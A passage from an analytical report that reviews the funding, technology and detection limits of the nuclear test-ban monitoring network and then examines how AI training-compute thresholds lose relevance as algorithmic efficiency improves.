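From 1997 to 2025 the commission's budget totalled about $3.15 billion, converted at the July 2025 exchange rate. About 80% went to verification, including $557.57 million (18% of the total budget) for the fund that pays for installing and upgrading stations. The rest of the verification money paid for work such as running stations, analysing data and preparing inspections.

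The 1997 estimate of construction costs was too low. Working Group B put the remaining investment for the whole verification programme, including communications and the data centre, at $130–140 million, but the station fund alone has received about four times that. Inflation accounts for a good part of the difference, as US prices have roughly doubled since 1997, and the fund has also paid for upgrades that a network only a few years old would not have needed.

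The forecast of annual costs has proved more accurate. Working Group B expected an operational system to cost $50 million a year to run, plus $30–40 million for verification staff. In today's prices, the total would be roughly $160–180 million. The proposed 2027 budget allocates about $111 million to verification. This is lower partly because the system is incomplete and no inspections take place.

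The 1997 outline divided costs into investment, running costs and staff, with no separate category for replacing equipment. This was understandable because the treaty was expected to enter into force within a few years, which would have left replacement to the permanent organization. But the treaty did not enter into force, and the first generation of equipment aged while the preparatory commission was still responsible for it.

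The published talks give no total for the cost of renewal over 20 years. The secretariat gave signatories detailed options and costings in a series of information papers, and Pérez Campos's talk includes a chart based on them. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar conclude only that the estimates suggest "a critical funding gap".

If replacing the network cost the same $557.57 million as installing and upgrading it, replacing it every 20 years would cost about $28 million a year, a fifth of the annual budget. Higher prices would raise this crude estimate, while sites that need no new roads or buildings would lower it. The commission spent $23.5 million from the station fund in 2025, but the difference between the two figures does not show the size of the funding gap, because it leaves out the backlog and the estimate could easily be wrong by half.

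### A flat budget and unpaid bills

The 2025 budget was $139.31 million, and the commission set the 2026 budget at the same figure. It collects contributions partly in dollars and partly in euros, and for budget purposes counts one euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the 2025 budget was worth about $149 million.

In November 2025 signatories adopted zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which keeps the budget the same even if prices rise. A month earlier the G-77 (2025), already worried about costs, had called for the looser policy of zero real growth where feasible, which lets a budget rise only with inflation. For 2027, the G-77 (2026) cited a proposed budget of $139.3 million that included a price adjustment of 2.2%. Because the total cannot rise, about $3 million of existing activity has to be cut to cover higher prices, before any money goes to additional renewals.

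A one-off surplus has softened the effect. The commission had $26.1 million left over from 2022–2023, which it would normally return to signatories. The signatories gave up $12.4 million of it, and $9.9 million of that went to sustaining the IMS. This helps for a couple of years, but the commission can't plan a 20-year programme around surpluses.

Some signatories are also not paying what they owe. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected 84.3% of that year's dollar contributions, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and the share of euro contributions collected fell by a similar amount. If the contributions due roughly matched the budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million were unpaid. That is more than twice the surplus money set aside for the stations. The EU (2026) noted a slight improvement by May 2026, but in August the G-77 referred to a "liquidity crisis" and measures to contain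 it.

Managers with a flat budget know how much money they will have and can choose what to cut. When contributions arrive late or not at all, managers may have to postpone whatever contract comes up next, and a large equipment order is easier to postpone than salaries.

States struggled to agree on the 2027 budget. The EU supported the proposal that the secretariat presented in May 2026, but the G-77 wanted a smaller price adjustment and more savings. The finance committee asked for a new version, and in June the EU (2026) still hoped for an early discussion that would lead to consensus. The EU also supported the update that the secretariat presented in July. In late August, Norway (2026) opposed across-the-board cuts but conceded that "difficult choices may become unavoidable".

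The argument over totals also reflects different priorities. The EU wants to protect the monitoring stations first, while the G-77 wants a balance between stations, the data centre and inspections, with reliable funding for training in developing countries. The G-77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the 66th Session* (2026) supports further talks on sustaining the IMS but insists that the network "at present remains provisional and testing in nature". Many G-77 members have few experts able to use the data, so a new digitizer on a distant island may be worth less to them than a trained analyst at home. Training also helps keep stations running, since local operators make many of the repairs.

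### Equipment for inspections that nobody can request

The commission is also renewing equipment for on-site inspections, which no state can demand until the treaty enters into force. Its projects include updating multispectral and infrared instruments bought earlier. In 2025 it upgraded the recording equipment for inspectors' first flight over a site and received two generators and five pods for carrying equipment by cargo aircraft. It scheduled its first large practice inspection since 2014 for October 2026 in Namibia.

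Inspection equipment can become obsolete without ever being used on a real inspection, and unlike the stations, it provides no information about nuclear tests before the treaty enters into force. A government looking for savings might reasonably start with this equipment, and Norway's readiness to discuss priorities across the different parts of the system leaves room for that. But the 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force would be little time to buy specialized instruments and train people to use them. The commission could perhaps keep a small set of equipment for training and delay buying the rest, if suppliers could deliver quickly.

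### Should states keep paying for an interim body?

In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, DiNanno mocks the idea of an "interim" body that has lasted nearly three decades. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it gives the CTBTO $29 million a year and also pays to run its own IMS stations, which DiNanno calls double billing. He wants the CTBTO to cover most of the cost of the American stations, and wants any further US support tied to clear goals.

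He also complains that hosts can withhold data. A Russian station shut down after a failed missile test in 2019, and the US State Department has accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations. Sustainment funding cannot fix this problem, because new instruments contribute nothing while the host government withholds their data.

DiNanno's claim that the organization has failed to stop nuclear arsenals from growing is weaker, because the network exists to detect explosions, and it detected North Korea's. His billing complaint is about how to divide costs, which governments could settle without letting stations decay. Withdrawing the $29 million altogether would be more serious, since it equals about a fifth of the annual budget.

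Supporters reply that delay raises the eventual cost. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list runaway costs from postponed work among their risks, along with the rising expense of maintaining obsolete equipment. This is plausible for a sea cable or a product about to be discontinued, but less obviously true of a robust sensor, and the secretariat itself saves money by keeping such sensors in use. The published talks contain no figures comparing the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting, which would be the best evidence for the claim.

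The CTBTO also argues that sustainment preserves the investment states have already made. Past spending alone is a poor reason to spend more. The decision should depend on the network's future value and the cost of restoring it after a lapse. States already use the data, which would remain useful even if the treaty never entered into force. Restoring the network could also take too long. The commission took almost ten years to reach its first 180 facilities, but the treaty would enter into force 180 days after the last required ratification.

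## Changes in detection methods since the test-ban network was designed

Replacing worn equipment with the same equipment makes sense only if the design is still good. The minimum requirements for the seismic stations date from May 1997, according to *CTBTO*, a chapter of a seismology manual (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012). Since then, engineers have built more sensitive detectors for radioactive gas, and programmers have found better ways to pick small events out of noisy data. Civilian seismic networks and commercial satellites have also let outsiders monitor test sites, which only a few governments could do before.

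### Detecting radioactive xenon

Seismic waves can show that something exploded underground, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split, show that an explosion was nuclear. Most of them stay trapped in the rock after an underground test, but xenon can escape because it is a noble gas and reacts with almost nothing. It may come out at once or seep through cracks for weeks, and the wind then carries it away.

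A noble gas station draws in air and separates out the xenon, which makes up less than one part in ten million of the atmosphere. A detector counts the decays of four radioactive forms of xenon, with half-lives from nine hours to twelve days. Many systems count only decays in which an electron and a photon arrive together, which excludes most stray radiation. Because the four forms decay at different speeds, their proportions help analysts estimate when the fission happened and whether a reactor or an explosion caused it. Analysts then use weather models to trace the air back towards possible sources.

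Newer systems can process more air in less time. The Swedish SAUNA III takes a 40-cubic-metre sample every six hours, according to Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) in *SAUNA III*. A larger sample contains more xenon atoms to count. A shorter collection time means that less of the short-lived xenon decays before measurement and less clean air gets mixed in. A plume that takes six hours to pass can fill a six-hour sample but would make up only a quarter of a 24-hour one.

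SAUNA III is one of four next-generation systems that the CTBTO describes in a conference poster. The others are French, Russian and American, and each must pass at least a year of testing. The French system was certified in 2021 (Couchaux, 2025, *Perspective for SPALAX-NG improvement*). Yet in August 2025 the CTBTO reported only one of the four types in certified operation, at stations in Brazil, Japan, Norway and Sweden.

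Installation has since picked up, with five next-generation systems added during 2025. But the total was 32 of the required 40 both in June and at the end of the year, so some of the new systems probably replaced older ones.

More sensitive detectors do not solve the problem of xenon from civilian sources, because they pick up more of it too. Hospitals use a radioactive form of technetium for scans, and producers usually obtain it by splitting uranium, which creates the same kinds of xenon as a bomb. Some of the gas escapes during processing, and the plume can drift over a distant monitoring station and look at first like a leak from a test. Nuclear power plants also release xenon in routine operation, as *First results of radioxenon detections of SAUNA III* (2025) notes in describing a new Lithuanian network, but a plant that makes medical isotopes can release far more than a power reactor.

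The detectors still measure xenon correctly, but where civil releases are common, a positive reading is weaker evidence of a nuclear test. The CTBTO has run an EU-funded project since 2008 to learn what xenon levels are normal. For the same purpose, it operates three transportable systems in Japan, one of which it moved to Fukuoka in January 2025. Companies that release xenon could also store it first. The amount of xenon-133, one of the four isotopes measured, halves about every five days, so a month in storage would remove some 98% of it. The test ban does not regulate these releases, so storage would depend on the companies' cooperation.

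### Finding small events with better software

The data centre in Vienna turns recordings into a list of events in three steps. First, a program compares each station's signal over a short period with its average over a longer one, and logs a detection when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A second program works out which detections at different stations came from the same event, normally requiring at least three stations. Analysts then correct the result and add events the programs missed.

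For the second step, the centre has relied on Global Association, a program from the 1990s that divides the Earth into a grid and looks for places where an event could explain the arrival times. Its intended successor, NET-VISA, uses a statistical model of how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them and how often stations report false detections. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections together. The program estimates much of this model from the lists that analysts have corrected.

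*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA reduced missed events by 60%. In routine use between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events that analysts eventually confirmed, while the older program found 70%. The share missed therefore fell from 30% to 14%, a similar reduction of a little over half.

NET-VISA had a much smaller effect on the finished list, because analysts had already been finding by hand most of the events that the old program, Global Association, missed. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found that using NET-VISA alongside Global Association added about seven events a day, or 4.6%. Most of these are small earthquakes, and the new program's main benefit is that it saves analysts work. Global Association had already detected all six North Korean tests.

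NET-VISA was trained mostly on earthquakes, so it might discount an explosion in a place where events are rare. The developers therefore gave every location some probability of an event. For North Korea's 2013 test, the penalty for an unusual location was about 13 points, against a total score of over 800. A much smaller test that only a few stations detected would have less evidence to outweigh the penalty.

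The developers must also decide how many false events to tolerate. More than half the events on NET-VISA's automatic list in 2018–2019 did not match one that analysts confirmed, and the old program's share was slightly higher. In a 2025 conference poster, Shashkin and colleagues describe a measure for tuning NET-VISA that counts a missed event as roughly ten times as bad as a false one. This weighting suits a treaty on nuclear tests, provided the centre can pay enough analysts to check the list.

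NET-VISA took a long time to replace the old method, even though the change required no treaty amendment. Researchers presented the idea in 2009, all the centre's analysts began using the program as a supplement in 2018, and the signatories' technical committee approved it as the analysts' starting point only in 2025. Part of the reason is that governments, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear test, so their own experts need to understand the software and reproduce its results.

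The centre is also rebuilding the system around these programs. Parts of its design go back to the 1980s, and years of patches have made the code hard to change. The third phase, which began in December 2018, builds on software donated by the United States. Experts from 25 countries had tested a new interface for analysts by July 2025, and the CTBTO expected to reach major milestones in 2026. The rebuild should make later improvements easier to add, but it will not in itself make the network more sensitive.

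Norway has contributed a tool that estimates the smallest event the network could have detected at a given place and time. The network's sensitivity can change significantly during periods of high noise, after large earthquakes or when key stations are down (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025, *Interactive event detection assessment of the International Monitoring System*). In 2025 the CTBTO was using the tool internally while it processed 20 years of archived data. It plans to open the tool to outside users afterwards, and a government investigating a suspicious date could then check how large an event the network might have missed that day.

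Waveform cross-correlation uses the recording of a known event as a template to search for weaker signals of the same shape. Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. In earlier trials, analysts who checked the method's results found enough valid events to add 50–70% to the official bulletin. A template works only for events close to the original one, so the method works better at old test sites than where nobody has tested before. The CTBTO is preparing it for special analyses at a government's request.

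All these programs can be run on old recordings, so they can find events that analysts overlooked years ago. Better software can also make a seismometer installed in 2003 more useful. In this part of the network, the processing is far more clearly outdated than the sensors.

### Civilian seismometers and satellites

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) distinguishes the treaty's network from the intelligence systems of individual states and from sensors that scientists run for other purposes, such as recording earthquakes. They are separate by design but often complement one another. A civilian station may be much closer to an explosion than any IMS station, and can pick up waves that would fade before reaching the IMS.

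The IMS can locate a North Korean nuclear test by itself, but South Korea has nearby arrays that record both ground shaking and low-frequency sound. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), these arrays have been especially useful for working out the depth and size of the tests.

Satellites can show preparations for a nuclear test, which seismometers cannot detect. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites commercial satellite images of new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, China's former test site. *ONN at CTBTO Science and Technology Conference 2025* (Open Nuclear Network) reports that the CTBTO's scientific conference that year included a talk on using satellite images to detect nuclear tests. The treaty's list of monitoring methods is clearly outdated in omitting satellites, and adding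 them would require a full amendment.

Satellite images often cannot show what happened underground. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* looked for evidence of the test that the United States says China carried out on 22 June 2020. The images neither supported nor disproved the allegation. Public earthquake catalogues showed nothing at the site that day, but they did show a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at a depth of ten kilometres. Kitov lists a magnitude 3.87 event from the CTBTO's bulletin in the same minute, so the civilian and official networks almost certainly recorded the same event.

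Satellites supplement the seismic network but do not replace it. If the negotiators had chosen satellites instead of seismometers in 1996, the verification system would now provide excellent images of tunnel entrances but much less information about what was happening inside.

### North Korea's tests and the one-kiloton goal

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and its six tests are the best evidence of how the network performs. The figures below come from Pérez Campos. The last column gives the area within which analysts were confident each explosion took place.

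| Date | Magnitude | Stations that detected it | Location area (square km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 102 | 193 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 108 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | 109 |

Much of the improvement reflects bigger explosions. Magnitude is logarithmic, and the last test shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly as the first. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 are a fairer comparison because their magnitudes were almost equal. The network gained 15 facilities between them, and six more stations detected the 2016 explosion, yet the area within which the network could locate it was slightly larger. By then the network was mature enough that a few more stations made little difference.

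Negotiators compared possible networks by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Coyne and colleagues call the one-kiloton figure a "notional concept", used for illustration. It influenced the number of stations and their sensitivity, but it is not a limit in the treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size.

The network has exceeded that goal. In 2012 the US National Academies judged that it could detect unmuffled explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world with 90% confidence. The CTBTO (2026) estimates that it can now identify events as small as about 500 tonnes as consistent with a nuclear explosion, which is harder than detecting them. It can do this even though the network is unfinished and much of its equipment is old.

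Critics stress the explosions that the network still cannot detect. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* cites higher figures from the 2012 study, a few kilotons worldwide and a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. These probably allow for attempts at concealment, which the 90% figure does not. The critics are right that the network cannot verify a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small, but the negotiators did not design it to do so alone, which is why they also provided for inspections.

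### The disputed event of June 2020

The US allegation that China conducted a nuclear test concerns the kind of test the network is least able to detect. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made it public on 6 February 2026. According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the head of the CTBTO replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date.

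On 17 February another American official gave an exact time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. It said both were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data could not show what caused them. The estimated positions are about 60 kilometres apart and, according to JIIA, well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

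NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the American official saw very little chance that the signal came from anything but an explosion. Part of the case is the ratio of compressional to shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways, usually produces more shear waves. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and recorded at a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible.

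The same kind of analysis can give a clear answer when the data are better. It helped confirm that two small seismic events in northern Iran in October 2024 were natural. The problem in 2020 was therefore too little signal, and more stations near Lop Nur would have helped more than a new theory of explosions.

Using newer software, Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for the region around Lop Nur and found 30 events, where the official bulletin contained one. Twenty fell in the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has checked the 30 events, and Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test. The search does show how much activity occurs below about magnitude 4, the smallest size that the bulletin reliably covers in this region.

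### Muffled explosions

The United States says that China hid the 2020 test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber. The shock spreads and weakens in the chamber before it reaches the rock, so the seismic waves are smaller than those from an ordinary underground test, where the device sits close to the rock.

The most effective muffling on record, in a salt dome cavity, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was, according to Liang, who cites the 2012 study. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 500-tonne explosion in a rock chamber could look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. Tunnels are easier to dig than spherical chambers but muffle explosions less. Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long cavities looked only about 5 to 10 times smaller.

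The National Academies estimated that in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America, even a fully decoupled test would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection by the IMS under 10%, assuming that analysts also use regional monitoring. Multiplying the CTBTO's 500 tonnes by a decoupling factor of 20 gives a much higher limit of ten kilotons for a test in rock. That figure exaggerates how large a test a country could hide, because 500 tonnes is the level at which the network can identify an explosion, and it can often detect much smaller ones.

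Digging the chamber is also a serious obstacle. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test needs a chamber about 20 metres in radius. If the volume must grow in proportion to the yield, a ten-kiloton test would need a radius of about 43 metres. Moving that much rock could be visible in satellite images, and the tester could not be sure beforehand how well the chamber would work.

A tester also has to contain the xenon. Gas can escape through cracks in hard rock, so a noble gas station could still detect an explosion that seismometers miss. Thick salt seals much better, but suitable deposits exist only in some places. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out that anyone testing in secret has to suppress every kind of signal at once. This is a good argument for renewing different kinds of station together, even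 if one seems to matter more.

The Soviet Union evaded detection at least once, when it set off a nuclear device in an existing cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, and seismic stations abroad did not pick it up. Researchers are still trying to find better ways to detect such explosions. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study decoupling, the use of a cavity to muffle an explosion's seismic signal. Scientists measured the ground motion, sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping tracer gases, and will use the results to improve their detection models (NNSA, 2026).

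These changes do not mean that the network's design is obsolete. American scientists had published results from a decoupled nuclear test by 1968, so the negotiators of the 1990s knew about the method. They accepted that some tests would be too small or too well muffled for remote sensors to identify, and relied on inspectors to investigate suspicious cases. They did not foresee that the sensors would operate for thirty years without inspectors.

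The one-kiloton goal may be more outdated than the sensors. According to the 2012 study, tests below 100 tons can be useful for checking weapon safety or developing simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 tons and one kiloton can be useful for improving weapon designs. The United States now accuses China of preparing tests of hundreds of tons, a range partly below what the CTBTO can identify. If governments care more about such tests than they did in 1996, the network could be inadequate even though it exceeds its original goal. At known test sites, templates from earlier explosions might lower the threshold to a few tons, but they would not help at a new site.

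### Why old sensors keep their meaning

The strength of an underground explosion's seismic waves depends on the yield, the geology and how the device is placed. These relationships do not change with time, so analysts can compare readings from well-calibrated seismometers for tests decades apart and use old recordings to search for new explosions.

Decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, weakens this argument but does not refute it. A muffled explosion can look far smaller than it is, so a reading gives only a rough idea of the yield. But the amount of muffling depends on the rock and the size of the chamber, and does not grow over time. Better tunnelling machines might make large chambers cheaper, but they would not increase the muffling a given chamber provides.

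Nuclear fission produces the same forms of xenon as when the network was designed, but a new isotope production plant can change how often a station detects them, even without a nuclear test. Analysts therefore have to keep studying the background levels of xenon to interpret readings.

A compute threshold would be even less protected against obsolescence than the test-ban network. However accurately FLOP are counted, no law of physics fixes how capable a model trained with a given number of them will be.

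## How compute thresholds go out of date

A treaty limit has to be set on a quantity that outsiders can check, and training compute is one of the few in AI development. Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack, but the number of operations used in training can be calculated from figures that data centres already record. These are the number of chips, their speed, the share of time they did useful work and how long they ran. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

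An inspector can also calculate this figure from the size of the model and its training data. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations per adjustable number in the model for every text fragment it processes. The developer can do the same calculation before training begins, so a regulator can step in before a dangerous model exists. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and most companies.

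Compute is only a proxy for capability. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but this pattern is most reliable among models built with similar methods, and the methods keep changing.

### More models above the number, more capability below it

Computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year over the past decade. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 165 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103–306) and 81 to exceed 10^26 (45–148).

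To get these numbers, they first projected the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year along with the stock of chips. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training share among models of different sizes, using a pattern from 2017–2023 in which models ten times larger received, as a group, 8 to 12.6 times as much compute. The results also depend on the share that goes to the single largest model, which they varied from 5% to 50%.

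The forecast is probably too low for a treaty. It draws on a database of only notable models, which omits some that are well below the largest. Kumar and Manning also warn that the European Union and the United States would regulate fewer models than the forecast includes, because some appear only in places such as China. But a treaty that included China would cover those too.

A threshold can instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit an inspectorate with a fixed staff. But a single enormous training run would raise the threshold for everyone else, and models that were worrying a few years earlier would no longer be covered.

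Better training methods and better data let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing. Models at that level would therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold even as they became easier to make. As this continues, the threshold misses a growing number of capable models and also covers more unremarkable ones.

These two drifts require opposite corrections. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers would raise the threshold every few years, while one who wants to control a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, would lower it. Two governments could agree to the same threshold with these different aims and discover the disagreement only when someone proposed to change it.

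### The decay formula

Let T be a threshold in FLOP, chosen because models with some dangerous capability currently need about that much training compute. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls each year. After t years, the same capability needs only

T / g^t

and the threshold would have to drop to this level to go on catching it.

Suppose the threshold T is 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force, and over that time the required compute would fall by a factor of about 6, to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 4.25 years, long enough for the required compute to fall by a factor of about 107, to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could then build the kind of model the negotiators were worried about with less than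 a hundredth of the compute that triggers the rule.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study used data on hundreds of published models to separate the contribution of better methods from that of more compute. It found that the compute needed for a set level of performance had halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the figure of 3 alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

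More recent estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho's survey of the studies for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The error bars across the studies it covers run from about 1.1 to 300.

Researchers have mostly used two methods to measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. One is to pick a capability level and track how much less compute later models used to reach it. The other is to fit an equation that links compute, capability and date across many models. Data for both methods are scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret and most capability tests become too easy within a few years.

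With so few data points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month for a year, g would be 5^12, or more than 200 million. The equations have a different weakness, which is that they may assume every company has equally good methods at any given time. Ho made this assumption in one of his own papers, and concedes that without it, progress could be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated.

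*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high-end estimate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. For each score, the study considers only models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The weighted average across scores is a factor of 60 a year, and the median is 16. According to Epoch AI, the study's overall guess is 20.

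Catch-up progress of this kind is the right measure for setting a threshold, because a regulator needs to know how little compute other developers need to match an existing capability. But the result is fragile because it depends on the lowest recorded compute figures, where a single bad estimate distorts it most.

### Why the rate depends on scale

The formula assumes that g is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions, one at a time, from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older type of network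 called an LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, far below the 22,000 that earlier work had estimated for 2012–2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared the two types of network at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. When the researchers extended the curves to the scale of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

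Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how algorithmic gains could depend on scale. A new network design might cut the compute needed by only about 10% for a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by 75% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If real progress follows this pattern, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP decays faster than one of 10^22 FLOP. The formula would then overstate the decay over long periods, because each reduction in the compute a capability requires moves it to a smaller scale, where further gains are slower.

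Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found fairly slow progress at small scale too. They trained models with various combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models.

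Scale-dependence is good news for anyone who has to set a threshold early, but there is little evidence for it at the scale a treaty would cover. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also left out training that happens after a model has learned to predict text. Ho points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods do not explain well.

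A treaty could also change the rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If a treaty capped training runs, or companies expected it to, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in runs under the cap.

### What the range does to a threshold

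The table shows the formula's results for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The lowest rate, 2.23, is the yearly gain that Epoch AI gives for Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at 10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Equivalent after 20 months | Equivalent after 4.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^23 |
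| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^18 |

After 20 months the lowest and highest results differ by a factor of more than 200, and after 4.25 years by about a million. The last figure in the table is hard to believe because it is less compute than Patel and Han used for some of their small test models, which they had to assess with fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. A 60-fold gain each year may describe a short period of catching up, but it can hardly continue for four years.

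Over 30 years, which is how long the test ban has gone without entering into force, the formula stops giving meaningful results. With g = 3 it gives 5 × 10^11 FLOP, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. With g = 10 it gives a ten-thousandth of one operation. Any given ability must require some minimum amount of computing, whatever the method, but nobody knows what that minimum is. There is also little reason to expect that developers in 2056 will still train models in a way that makes today's count of operations relevant.

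### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

New data from OpenAI suggest that progress has sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about one half.

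In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

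Loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it uses better methods, so it does not follow that g has risen sevenfold. More compute pushes a model above a compute threshold, while better methods let an equally good model stay below it. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP.

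A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. This would explain the jump, and would make much of the acceleration a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the wider speed-up in AI research. Both could be right, since applying saved-up research is also an efficiency gain. Negotiators choosing a number today should treat 3 as a cautious estimate of g for large models, but they cannot get a better one from the loss data alone.

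### Capability that pretraining compute does not explain

For almost three years before the jump, OpenAI's models improved greatly with little change in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all the progress between them to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

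Reinforcement learning is the most important of these later stages. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

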